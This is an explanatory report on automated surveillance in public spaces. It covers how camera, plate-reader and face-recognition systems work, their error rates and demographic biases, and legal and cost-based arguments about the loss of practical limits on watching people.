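# Automated surveillance and the loss of practical limits on monitoring people in public spaces

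## Watching people in public and what used to limit it

Automated surveillance is monitoring in which software, rather than a person, does the identifying, following, searching or alerting. In public places it works mostly through cameras on lamp posts, in shops, on police cars and above roads. People in public have always been visible to anyone nearby, but most went unwatched, largely because watching takes a lot of work.

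The old way for police to learn where someone went during a month is to tail them. Keeping one officer on the target around the clock for thirty days takes ninety eight-hour shifts, and one officer at a time is too few, since the target will soon notice a lone follower or lose one at a traffic light. The tail also has to begin before anything of interest happens. In a city with license plate readers, cameras record each passing vehicle's plate, time and place in a searchable database. An officer can type in a plate number and get the month's sightings. Cahn, a lawyer at New York University's Information Law Institute, pointed out in 2024 that the same kind of query can show where a driver parked two years earlier. The database covers only the places where a camera stood, but police can search it even if nobody had a reason to follow the driver at the time.

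The labor of tailing someone is a practical limit, meaning a restraint on surveillance that comes from cost, labor, attention or difficulty rather than from a legal rule. A legal limit, such as a warrant requirement, binds even an agency with unlimited staff, and an officer who ignores it breaks the law. An agency can overcome a practical limit by spending money, which is not in itself unlawful. A practical limit also differs from a technical impossibility. No Victorian police force could have learned, at any price, where a stranger had been the previous Tuesday if nobody had noticed the stranger there. Police could always tail somebody, and did when a case seemed worth the officers' time, but they could not tail everybody. They therefore had to ration surveillance, and usually had to suspect someone before watching them.

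Surveillance has five stages (collecting, keeping, analyzing, sharing and acting on information), and a different shortage used to limit each one. Collecting information required a person on the spot. An interviewee in *Caught on camera*, Police Professional's trade-press account of policing in London's financial district, calls constables on every street corner "an expensive way to secure an area". Keeping it depended on memory, notebooks and shelf space, and early camera systems filled banks of videotapes before digital recorders replaced the tapes.

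Analyzing footage took attention, which people have little of. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), in *Optimising CCTV footage review*, warned that people reviewing recordings are poor at noticing when the person in one clip is not the person in the next, and often overestimate how well they will do. Sharing footage required someone to know whom to ask and then to ask them. The head of the City of London's police control center told IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, that in the early days of the City's cameras, finding a camera meant going through a switchboard. By 1998 the force could link its network to the cameras of the neighboring Metropolitan Police (Notton, 1998, *The use of technology in policing the City of London*). Acting on what was seen took officers and hours of paperwork, so police dealt informally with a good deal of petty misbehavior or let it go. The Centre for Crime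 and Justice Studies published an early warning that automation would change this. It gave the example of speeding tickets, where a camera detects the car, software matches the plate to a license holder, and the ticket goes out in the post.

### Cameras without enough watchers

Conventional video surveillance ended the shortage of pictures but not the shortage of people to watch them. Twenty cameras running day and night produce 480 hours of video every day, which would take sixty eight-hour shifts to watch live, one screen at a time. Norris and Armstrong use a system of that size in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* to show why operators have to choose whom to watch. Chicago now has more than forty thousand cameras in one integrated network, according to McInerney (2026) in *Eagle Eyes*. By the same arithmetic, they produce at least 960,000 hours of video a day, more than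 any city could hire people to watch.

For decades, hardly anyone watched surveillance video. Jeff Bier of the Embedded Vision Alliance, an industry group for cameras that interpret what they record, wrote in inVISION's *Privacy through Obscurity* that people can view only a minuscule fraction of it, and that owners erase most of it unseen unless a crime or accident has occurred nearby. Bier gives no figures, so his claim is best read as an insider's description of normal practice. It is consistent with research on the people who monitor the screens.

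Tickner and Poulton (1973) had people watch pictures from cameras in a prison and report suspicious events. The watchers caught 83% of events with four screens, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. Operators seem to be aware of this limit. When Wallace and Diffley (1998) interviewed operators, 82% said they were confident only with sixteen screens or fewer, and half said they were comfortable with up to four.

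It is less clear how long attention lasts. A figure of 20 minutes circulates widely, and SecuriGroup's *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring* still recommends shifts of about that length for intensive watching. One much-used source for the figure is Mary Green's 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, available from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Green states that after only 20 minutes of watching and evaluating screens, most people's attention has fallen "well below acceptable levels". She bases this on experiments that Sandia National Laboratories ran for the Department of Energy some twenty years earlier, but does not say how many people took part, what they were looking for, how many events they missed, or what level counted as acceptable. A decline in attention is believable, since *See no evil*, a review of research on surveillance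 work, lists information overload, distraction and long shifts among the difficulties of the job. But the 20-minute figure is a rule of thumb from about 1979 rather than a constant of human attention.

Green advises schools to record everything and have a guard look at a live screen only when something prompts it, such as an alarm or a visitor at a locked door. The guard then has only one decision to make and can make it well. Software that raises alerts extends this arrangement to whole cities.

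*Surveillance, Order and Social Control* (Norris, 1997), a study of three British control rooms, gives the fullest account of what operators did before such software. Observers shadowed 25 operators for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996 and recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator followed someone for more than a minute or watched at the request of police or security guards. These occurred about three times every two hours, and three quarters lasted six minutes or less. Someone was sent to the scene in only 45 cases, and 12 of those ended in an arrest, roughly one for every 49 hours of observation. Operators had no power to intervene or to order the police to come. In the control room with the weakest ties to the police, they hesitated to call even with clear evidence on screen, and the police often failed to respond when they did. Operators also kept almost no files on individuals,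 so they did not know who most people in the street were.

The shortage of operators limited the total amount of surveillance but did not protect everyone equally. Operators had no information about who was up to what, so they chose targets by appearance, guided by their own prejudices. Nine in ten targeted surveillances were of men, and four in ten were of teenagers. Operators picked out black people between one and a half and two and a half times as often as their share of the population would predict. The largest group of targets, nearly four in ten, were watched for "no obvious reason".

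### Checking plates by hand in the City of London

Before it had machines that could do the job, the City of London, the capital's financial district of about a square mile, tried to inspect everyone who drove in. In April 1993 an IRA truck bomb on a street called Bishopsgate killed a man and devastated the area. That July the police closed 18 roads and put checkpoints on eight others, creating a cordon that the press called the "ring of steel". Two or three officers stood at each checkpoint. The Independent's *Ring of steel makes a rusty start* reported that they waved most vehicles through to avoid jams, and that on London Bridge they stopped only one van in fifteen minutes. A taxi driver told the paper that the checkpoints were pointless unless they stopped many people, but that doing so would bring everything to a halt.

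Labor was the obvious constraint. *Cameras plan for City 'ring of steel'* (Walker, 1993) reported that, by August, 93 extra officers had been working in the City of London since the bombing. By early 1995 the permanently manned checkpoints had gone. In a written answer in Hansard (1995), the record of the UK Parliament, a Home Office minister said the change was meant to make police deployment more flexible and less predictable.

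At first, cameras took over only the collection of information. Officers still wrote down plate numbers by hand and looked over the photographs of drivers. Cahn judged that doing this across the whole city would have taken more police officers than London had. Bain (1996) reports in *City police tighten security ring* that by December 1996 the entry points had 27 cameras, which photographed every plate and every driver's face. Bain also watched an officer take about 45 seconds to stop a van, question its driver and let it go.

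By then the police were preparing to have software read number plates and check them against other data within four seconds. An engineering paper on the cordon, *The City of London traffic and environmental zone*, explains that cameras are "generally reactive unless significant human resources are allocated", so the scheme needed automation to deliver its full benefits at an acceptable cost. The new system came into use in 1997. That summer Statewatch's *UK*, a brief notice drawn from a police journal, reported that it checked 10,000 vehicles an hour at peak times. Stopping that many vehicles for 45 seconds each would have taken 125 officers working without a pause. The comparison is rough, since an officer at a roadblock also asks questions and looks in the back.

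Potter (2004) reported in *Criminals are the bait for Big Fish* that the plate-reading system scanned 75 million vehicles in its first three years and led police to arrest 1,200 people, some for murder and armed robbery. That is one arrest for every 62,500 scans. Before 1997, the plates were already in plain view and any officer could lawfully have read them. But an officer checking plates by hand had to choose which ones were worth the time, while the software checks them all. Critics had anticipated this since 1982, when the authorities tested an automatic reader near the Dartford Tunnel, east of London. The campaign group No CCTV (2013) quotes a warning from an account of those trials that such a device turns every car into a potential suspect, to be checked "without any grounds of suspicion".

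### A protection that nobody wrote down

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) describes this pattern in general terms. He starts from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, under which a person has a legal right against interference when other people have a duty to refrain from it. The right benefits its holder by restraining other people. Laws can produce this restraint, but so can prices, social norms and physical or technical obstacles. Some obstacles are deliberate, like a fence. Others are by-products of the state of technology, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. When such a constraint reliably prevents unwanted behavior, legislators have no reason to forbid that behavior and may never notice the constraint.

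One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. American court records are public, and they have long contained social security numbers and financial details. To find these, someone had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what could be thousands of pages. This was possible, but too laborious for anyone to do often or at random. Then courts put searchable records online. No privacy law had protected this information, but people lost about as much as if a legislature had repealed one. Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and argues that supporters of a later statute can defend it as continuing an old protection, which is usually easier to win than a new right.

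Legal rules may still be weaker than the practical limits they replace. A statute deters people by threatening a penalty, and how well it deters them depends on their chance of being caught and convicted. A practical limit prevents most people from starting. Once a searchable record of everyone's movements exists, a rule against misusing it has to deter people who are already able to misuse it.

Surden's theory of structural constraints fits the watching of whole populations better than the watching of one suspect. It treats these constraints as close to all-or-nothing, with a behavior blocked while the constraint exists and possible once it is gone. Tailing a suspect was expensive but never blocked, and police paid for it when they cared enough. Automation removes their need to choose whom to follow.

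A harder question is whether society relied on these practical limits at all. Surden rightly argues that the absence of a law does not show that anyone decided to leave people unprotected, but it does not show that anyone meant to protect them either. Technological limits may have accidentally shielded people from scrutiny they had no claim to escape. Surden's framework is good for detecting when a protection has disappeared, but it cannot settle whether to restore it. Surden grants that whether an interest deserves protection is a policy question, and that structural constraints are blunt and block harmless or useful conduct along with the rest. For example, the labor required to check every plate also kept the City's police from finding some of the 1,200 people they later arrested.

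Three questions remain. The factual question is what automated systems have changed at each of the five stages, and how far the cost of watching one more person has fallen. The moral question is whether anyone is wronged when police or companies can more easily learn what any passer-by could have seen, and the answer is not obvious. The legal question is how the law deals with this change, given that much of it was written when following everyone was impractical.

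## How automated camera systems identify, follow and search

An automated camera system turns video into records that a computer can search. Software finds the people and vehicles in each frame, follows them from one frame to the next, tries to recognize them on other cameras, and reads plates or compares faces. It stores the results so an officer can search them later or the system can send an alert at once. Few systems do all of this; a basic license plate reader, for instance, does not compare faces.

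### From pictures to records

A video is a rapid series of still frames, each a grid of colored dots called pixels. Software called a detector draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it, for example, as "person" or "truck". The detector is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on pictures in which people have marked the cars, bags and bicycles. Training adjusts the numbers until the network can mark such objects in new pictures.

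The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson explains in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* that errors often start with the choice of training pictures. A detector trained on pictures without motorcycles or scooters may mistake them for bicycles. Ferguson's description of detection as a search through stored images for a match is a simplification, because a neural network does not search its training pictures once it is running.

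Tracking software then links the boxes. It predicts where each box should be a fraction of a second later, finds a similar box near that spot, and gives both the same number. If someone walks behind a bus, the software may give them a new number, or somebody else's, when they reappear. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes a test that had to correct for broken tracks. The product logged each unbroken run of frames as one "appearance", so testers had to merge appearances when something had blocked the view or two cameras had caught the same person.

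Re-identification software follows a person or vehicle from one camera to another by matching appearance, without needing a name or a face. *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional version, in which an operator supplies a cropped picture of the target and the software looks for that person in pictures from the other cameras. Much of the information comes from clothing, so the software can lose someone who changes coats, and two people in the same uniform are easy to confuse. Vehicles often have more distinctive features. Toohey (2026) reports in *License plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month* that a scan can capture a vehicle's color, make and model, and marks as small as a bumper sticker.

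Travel times between cameras help to narrow the candidates. At a factory and a university campus, each with 16 cameras, Kim and colleagues recorded the shortest, median and longest times people took to walk between pairs of cameras. Their system rules out a candidate who reached the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than anyone in the data. The upper limit is risky outside a test, since it would exclude somebody who stopped to talk.

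Reading a license plate is simpler than recognizing a face, because plates exist to identify vehicles. Software locates the plate and converts its characters into text, which police can link to a registered owner. Every correct reading of a plate gives the same text, so an ordinary database lookup can find every recorded sighting of a car. Face recognition has to measure how alike two images are, because photographs of the same face are never identical.

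### How a face becomes a vector

Face recognition software cuts the face out of the picture, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Older systems measured features such as the distance between the eyes, but no single number in a modern vector has such a plain meaning. Developers train the network to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. They train networks for bodies and vehicles in the same way, using pictures of whole figures or cars.

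A common measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector has length 1 and contains three numbers instead of hundreds. A stored photograph has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), a new photograph of the same person has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a stranger's photograph has (0, 0.6, 0.8). The two photographs of the same person score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the stranger's scores 0.36 against the stored photograph.

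A match threshold is the minimum score at which the software treats two faces as the same person. A threshold of 0.9 would give the right answer in both of these cases. With real faces the scores overlap, because some strangers look alike and some photographs of the same person are poor. A higher threshold therefore produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that scores are not probabilities. Developers use different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so a score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of a match.

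Live systems need a similarity threshold to trigger alerts automatically. In an investigation, the software can rank the most similar faces and leave the choice to a person. Without a threshold, the search always returns faces, even when the person in the picture is not in the collection.

The system stores each sighting as a short record with the camera, the time, a small picture, the labels, any plate text and the vectors. Live alerts and retrospective searches use the same comparison. For an alert, the software compares each new sighting with a stored watchlist. For a retrospective search, it compares a plate or picture that an officer picks with stored sightings, as far back as the retention period allows.

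### Three police uses

Ferguson studies real-time crime centers, where police combine data from cameras, license plate readers and gunshot sensors. He distinguishes three uses of video analysis there: monitoring live feeds, searching recorded footage and sending alerts about unusual activity.

In live monitoring, officers move from camera to camera on a "virtual patrol" of the streets. They can do this without any analysis software, as operators in British control rooms did in the 1990s. When the software is on, the system also identifies and stores what passes every connected camera, whether or not an officer is watching that feed.

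Retrospective search starts from a reported crime. Officers have always been able to rewind a recording from a known place and time. Analysis software also lets them search the network for every white van or red hat and trace one of them backward. Ferguson's example is the actor Jussie Smollett, who told Chicago police that two masked men had attacked him. No camera had recorded the reported attack, but investigators identified the suspects by tracing their route back to where they had come from. They used video from public and private cameras and from inside a vehicle, all recorded when nobody had any reason to follow the two men. Police concluded that Smollett had paid the men to stage the attack.

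Anomaly alerts flag events that are unusual for a place, such as movement in an empty park at two in the morning or a bag that nobody picks up. Ferguson gives the example of illegal dumping along a river. Posting officers on the bank for weeks would cost too much, but an alert for trucks is easy to set up and works because trucks have little other reason to be there. Normal activity is harder to define on a busy street, and software may mistake a game of tackle football for a fight. Ferguson judged that few police systems used anomaly detection and that automated flagging of suspicious behavior had not gone beyond pilot projects. Alerts for a listed plate or face are easier to build because the software only has to check for matches against a list and doesn't need a model of what is normal.

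### Searching footage by description

Older analysis software can search only for categories its designers chose. An officer cannot search for umbrellas, for example, unless the software was trained to recognize them. Vision-language models loosen this restriction because developers train them on pictures paired with captions, so that a picture and a sentence describing it produce similar vectors. An officer can then search with a phrase like "woman in a yellow raincoat pushing a bicycle" instead of a photograph. Video-language models apply the same idea to sequences of frames, so officers can search for actions as well as objects.

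Researchers have worked for years on searching images for a person who matches a description. *Speech-based Person Retrieval* (2026) reports that early methods compared a whole description with a whole image, later ones matched details, and recent ones build on large vision-language models. The paper itself uses spoken descriptions because written ones are not always available. All of these methods rank people by how well they fit the description. In a crowd, a description such as "man in a dark jacket" will fit many people.

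Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use software tools, could narrow such a vague description down to one person. Their gallery held 1,273 people. The agent could question a simulated witness about the target's appearance, ask where in an area the witness had seen the target, and check travel times between cameras. The main score rewards both correct answers and short conversations:

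score = average of *s* × (fewest turns needed / turns used)

Here *s* is 1 for a correct identification and 0 for a wrong one, and the fraction is at most 1. An agent that always found the right person but took twice as many turns as needed would score 0.5. The best agent scored 0.383 on tasks about where the witness had seen the target and 0.590 on tasks about when. Kim and colleagues call the benchmark "far from solved".

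Those scores do not show how often the agent would succeed with a city's cameras, because real footage and real witnesses would be harder to work with. The agent worked from a table of 24 attributes for each person, so it did not have to recognize a coat's color in blurry video. The simulated witness also gave correct answers about sex, clothing color, place and time, and admitted uncertainty about other details of the target's appearance. However, the results date from April 2026, and language models have improved since.

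Language models can also interpret video. Ferguson describes an experiment in which researchers gave footage from Ring doorbell cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and asked whether it showed a crime and whether to call the police. The models gave inconsistent answers. Developers have since replaced all three with much stronger models, so the experiment is weak evidence about current accuracy. But it does point to a lasting problem, since a city's choice of supplier could affect whether police respond to the same conduct.

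Police already use simpler versions of these searches. BriefCam, which Ferguson discusses, sorts recorded video by objects and their features. Flock Safety is the largest US supplier of license plate readers. Hively (2026), in *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, reports that Flock's systems also track vehicle features and pedestrians, and feed this data and drone footage into searchable AI databases for police and private customers.

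### The scale of the largest plate network

By mid-2026 Flock had between 90,000 and 100,000 cameras on public roads and collected about 20 billion plate reads a month, according to company figures in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*. *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways* (Sherman, 2026) gives a newer count of 104,883 cameras in 49 states, most of them in cities.

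Flock's 100,000 cameras make 20 billion plate reads a month, or roughly 6,700 per camera per day. The network records 75 million reads in less than three hours, while the plate-reading system around the City of London took three years to scan that many vehicles. These figures are for reads, not distinct vehicles, so a commuter who passes five cameras twice a day adds ten.

At this scale, software that misread only one plate in a thousand would create 20 million wrong records a month. Most would do no harm because nobody would look them up, but a few would match a stolen car's plate or place a vehicle in a town it never visited. Ferguson told The Record that plate readers also connect to much larger police databases, which can hold body-camera video, drone footage and records of people's social media activity. A wrong read can then become linked to this other information.

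### Why rare errors can outnumber correct alerts

Two illustrations with invented numbers show how a system with low error rates can still be wrong much of the time.

In the first illustration, cameras scan 100,000 faces, including those of two people on a watchlist. The software detects 90% of listed people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 unlisted people. On average, it produces about 10 false alerts (100,000 ÷ 10,000) and 1.8 true ones (2 × 0.9). An officer who responds to an alert has only about a 15% chance of finding the right person, even though the software correctly ignores 99.99% of unlisted people.

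The result depends on the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the list. If 200 listed people walked past instead of two, the same software would produce 180 true alerts and still about 10 false ones. Police who report that most of their alerts were correct may therefore have accurate software or have put their cameras where many wanted people pass.

Suppose tracking software follows someone through ten camera-to-camera links and gets each link right 95% of the time. If errors at different links are independent, the chance that the whole track is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty links, it falls to 36%. For a ten-link track to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

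In practice, tracking errors are correlated across cameras. A man in a bright orange coat may be easy to follow on all ten cameras, while a man in a dark suit at rush hour is hard to follow on any of them. An incorrect track can also mislead more than a missing one, because after a single wrong link, the rest of the track may accurately record someone else's movements.

### What official tests have found

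The National Physical Laboratory published the newest official test of live face recognition in March 2026. It tested Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police use, on video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times among ordinary crowds. The laboratory compared their faces with about 180,000 police custody photographs, then scaled down the false alert rates to match smaller, more realistic watchlists. The table converts its rates for a list of 18,000 photographs into expected false alerts per 100,000 unlisted people.

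| Match threshold | Listed people detected | False alerts per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | about 120 |
| 50 | 91.7% | about 53 |
| 55 | 89.3% | about 18 |
| 60 | 86.7% | about 5 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes most false alerts but misses about seven more of every hundred people on the list. A shorter list also reduces false alerts, because each photograph on it is another chance for a false match. With 1,800 photographs and a threshold of 55, the expected false alert rate falls to fewer than two per 100,000. Essex Police use a threshold of 55. According to their *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Police Chief Scientific Adviser told them that lowering it to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications, which was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts.

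The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 55. This is weak reassurance about false alerts, since only seven occurred, involving three volunteers, two Black and one Asian. Lower thresholds produced enough errors to compare the groups. At 50, against the full list of 180,000, the false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white men and women. At 40, it was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women. The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55 and above, but not at 50 with a list of 18,000.

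Retrospective searches show a similar pattern. UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. In a National Physical Laboratory test, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. These rates also depend on the threshold. The Home Office has bought replacement software, which it says police can use at settings that show no significant demographic differences.

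The choice of setting depends partly on how many leads police want. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

Face recognition algorithms vary widely in how much their false match rates differ between groups. In examples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for eastern European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. NIST warns that such ratios depend on who is in the gallery of faces being searched. Its test gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which created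 more chances for false matches among East Asian women, but this imbalance could explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches and false matches have different causes. Misses often come from poor pictures, such as underexposed images of dark-skinned people or images from a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. Police can improve the lighting or move the camera. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, so better lighting will not fix them. They occur because the software gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, which can happen when its training data included too few people from those groups.

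The most accurate algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a supplier's account of NIST results, reports a search of 12 million mugshots in which the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people who were among the mugshots and wrongly returned a match in 0.3% of searches for people who were not. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests and had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches visa and border photographs. Mugshots and visa photographs are much easier to match than images of people in a crowd on a pavement.

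### How the street differs from the test

Even the National Physical Laboratory's street video was fairly favorable to the software. The organizers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and every day of filming was bright and sunny. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken the same day they walked past, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. The detection rate still ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus.

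University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system in the field with paid actors. At the same threshold of 55, it identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory's figure was 89%. Differences in light, camera position or software version could have contributed to the gap. A detection rate of 50.7% would cut the true alerts in the first illustration from 1.8 to about one.

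The Cambridge study also found that the system was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants correctly than other participants. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that Black offenders who walk past the cameras are therefore more likely to be caught than other offenders. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that false alerts were rare, but four of the six misidentified people were Black, in a sample that was about one-quarter Black.

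Essex Police paused their deployments over these concerns and resumed them in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. The laboratory's false-match rate for a watchlist of 1,800 people would produce about six. A shorter watchlist could explain the difference, as could poorer pictures, which tend to lower the scores of both true and false matches. Poorer pictures would also fit the low detection rate in the Cambridge test. The announcement cannot show how many people on the watchlist the system missed, because nobody knows who they were.

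Police forces rely on human review to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check every match from the national database. This is hard because the software picks out the most similar faces among millions, so a wrong candidate will often look like the person being sought. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

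## What it costs to watch someone

One measure of the practical limit on tailing people is how much it costs. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the hourly cost to American investigators of tracking someone on foot, by car and with several electronic devices. It then proposes that courts treat a steep fall in that cost as a sign that people have lost some privacy.

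### The price of following one suspect

Bankston and Soltani modeled their cost estimates on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days. They imagined federal agents secretly and continuously following a car through a city and its suburbs. They counted costs specific to the investigation, such as wages, fuel and service fees, but left out equipment and the time agents later spend reviewing what they collected.

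Bankston and Soltani base their estimates on the hourly cost of an FBI agent. Pay and benefits came to about $130,962 a year, or about $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. To follow someone covertly, agents form a "surveillance box" around the target, so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the target turns. Five agents on foot cost $250 an hour. Five cars with one agent each cost $275, because each car adds about $5 an hour in running costs. If anything, the $275 estimate is low, because their figure for a single car assumes two agents, one to drive and one to navigate. Five cars staffed that way would cost $525 an hour.

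A radio beeper is a transmitter that agents hide on a car and can follow from two to four miles away. Since they don't need to keep the car in sight, two agents in a single vehicle can do the work of five, but they still have to follow it. A stingray, which imitates a cell tower to locate nearby phones, also takes two agents in a vehicle. With a GPS device, nobody has to follow the car. Agents spend four working hours fitting and removing it, at a cost of $200, and pay a service fee of about $40 a month. Phone companies already hold location data on their customers and supply it to police for a fee.

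| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 | $33,600 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Stingray | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
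| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Four weeks of GPS tracking cost less than one hour of covert pursuit by car. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani describes GPS tracking as 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect. That ratio is for a single day, and it rises to 770 over 28 days because officers' wages accumulate while the total price of GPS tracking stays at $240.

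The savings also let the FBI follow more people at once. After the *Jones* ruling, the bureau said it had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS devices or turn them off. Covering 3,000 targets with five agents each would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 the FBI had in total. If agents worked fifty-hour weeks, the FBI would need about 50,000 of them.

### The tenfold rule

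The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued that courts tighten the constitutional limits on searches when technology gives police new powers, and relax them when it helps criminals. Bankston and Soltani wanted a way to measure such shifts. Under their rule of thumb, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth. Police would then normally need a warrant, and the effort of getting one would replace some of the effort that technology had removed.

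The rule matches what the Supreme Court had said about tracking cars on public roads. In the 1980s the Court allowed police to use beepers, which cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of only 2.6. Tracking a car for 28 days with a beeper costs almost 300 times as much as with a GPS device, and in *Jones* five justices thought such long GPS tracking went too far. But Bankston and Soltani designed the rule to fit these cases, so the match is weak evidence for it. Any threshold between three and nearly three hundred would have sorted the cases the same way.

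Results also depend on which older technique is the baseline. Bankston and Soltani use the generation just before, so they compare GPS with beepers rather than with tailing by car. A GPS device costs $240 whether it runs for an hour or a month. By their figures, it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours, but ten times cheaper than a five-car tail after nine. A suspect whom police tracked for twelve hours would therefore have a claim if the baseline were the five cars, but not if it were the beeper.

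Comparing each new technique only with the one before it can also miss a large fall in cost that happens in small steps. Suppose the cost of covert tracking drops from $275 an hour to $40, then to $6, then to 90 cents. No single drop is tenfold, yet the last technique costs about 300 times less than the first. Courts could avoid this by always comparing new techniques with tailing, but then almost any method that doesn't require agents to follow someone in person would fail the test, however little it revealed.

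As prices keep falling, the ratio of old to new costs becomes less informative. A drop from 40 cents an hour to 4 cents is tenfold, but 40 cents was already too low to deter anyone. Bankston and Soltani avoid this problem by placing GPS and phone tracking in the same generation of technology, but courts must then decide where a generation begins.

The cost of tracking someone depends on whose costs are counted. T-Mobile charged police about 93 times as much as Sprint did for 28 days of much the same location data. If a suspect's rights depended on the fee, a phone company could alter them by changing its prices. The fee also leaves out most of the cost of the tracking, since phone companies and their customers had already paid for the network.

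Bankston and Soltani concede that the number ten is "somewhat arbitrary" and treat cost as one factor among several. A tenfold fall in cost is good evidence that a practical limit has weakened, but, like Surden's framework, it cannot settle whether the law should replace that limit.

### From wages to subscriptions

The total cost of watching people can be written as a fixed cost plus a marginal cost:

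total cost = *F* + *m* × *h*

The average cost of watching one person for one hour (a person-hour) is *F*/*h* + *m*, where *F* is what an agency pays to have the system at all, *h* is the number of person-hours watched, and *m* is the cost of each additional person-hour. In tailing, *F* is small and *m* is $275, so following twice as many suspects costs about twice as much. In a network of license plate readers, software does the work that people do in tailing, so nearly all the spending is in *F* and recording twice as many drivers adds almost nothing to the total cost.

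Norfolk, Virginia, is a useful example because a lawsuit over its plate readers put the details on record. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) describes 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, running around the clock, with as many as four at one intersection. Posting one person at each of the 75 sites all year would take 657,000 hours of work:

75 sites × 24 hours × 365 days × $50 = $32.85 million a year

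One observer per site could not keep up with the traffic. The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), written by lawyers for the two drivers who sued, cites a count of 41 million vehicles over 29 days in spring 2025. That averages 13 a minute per site, day and night, which is faster than anyone can write down plates for long.

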